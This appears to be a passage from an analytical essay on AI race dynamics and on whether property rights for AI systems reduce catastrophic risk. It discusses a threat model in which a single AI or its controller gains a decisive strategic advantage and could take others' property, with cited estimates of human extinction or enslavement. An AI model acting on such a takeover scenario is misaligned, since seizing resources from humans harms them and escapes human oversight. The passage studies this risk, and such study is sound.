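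Rivals may also misjudge how large the lead will become. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) warns that states will race if they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It proposes making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on how the United States and the Soviet Union stabilised their nuclear rivalry. The effect on claim-holders depends on whose systems become more resilient. A rival that can survive an attack can still retaliate if the leader breaks a deal, but a leader whose data centres are safe from sabotage has less reason to keep its deals.

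Assadi concedes that his argument fails if one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage. A single AI that could do everything for itself would have no other owners to reassure and would lose nothing by taking their property. The same would be true of a state or company with complete control of such an AI. Assadi puts the chance of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5–10% even if AI systems have property rights, and about twice that if they don't. Much of the risk that remains with property rights comes from this case. Whoever held the advantage could still choose to pay, and honoring a 1% claim might mean giving up almost nothing it cared about. Whether it paid would depend on its values and on the rules developers had trained into the AI.
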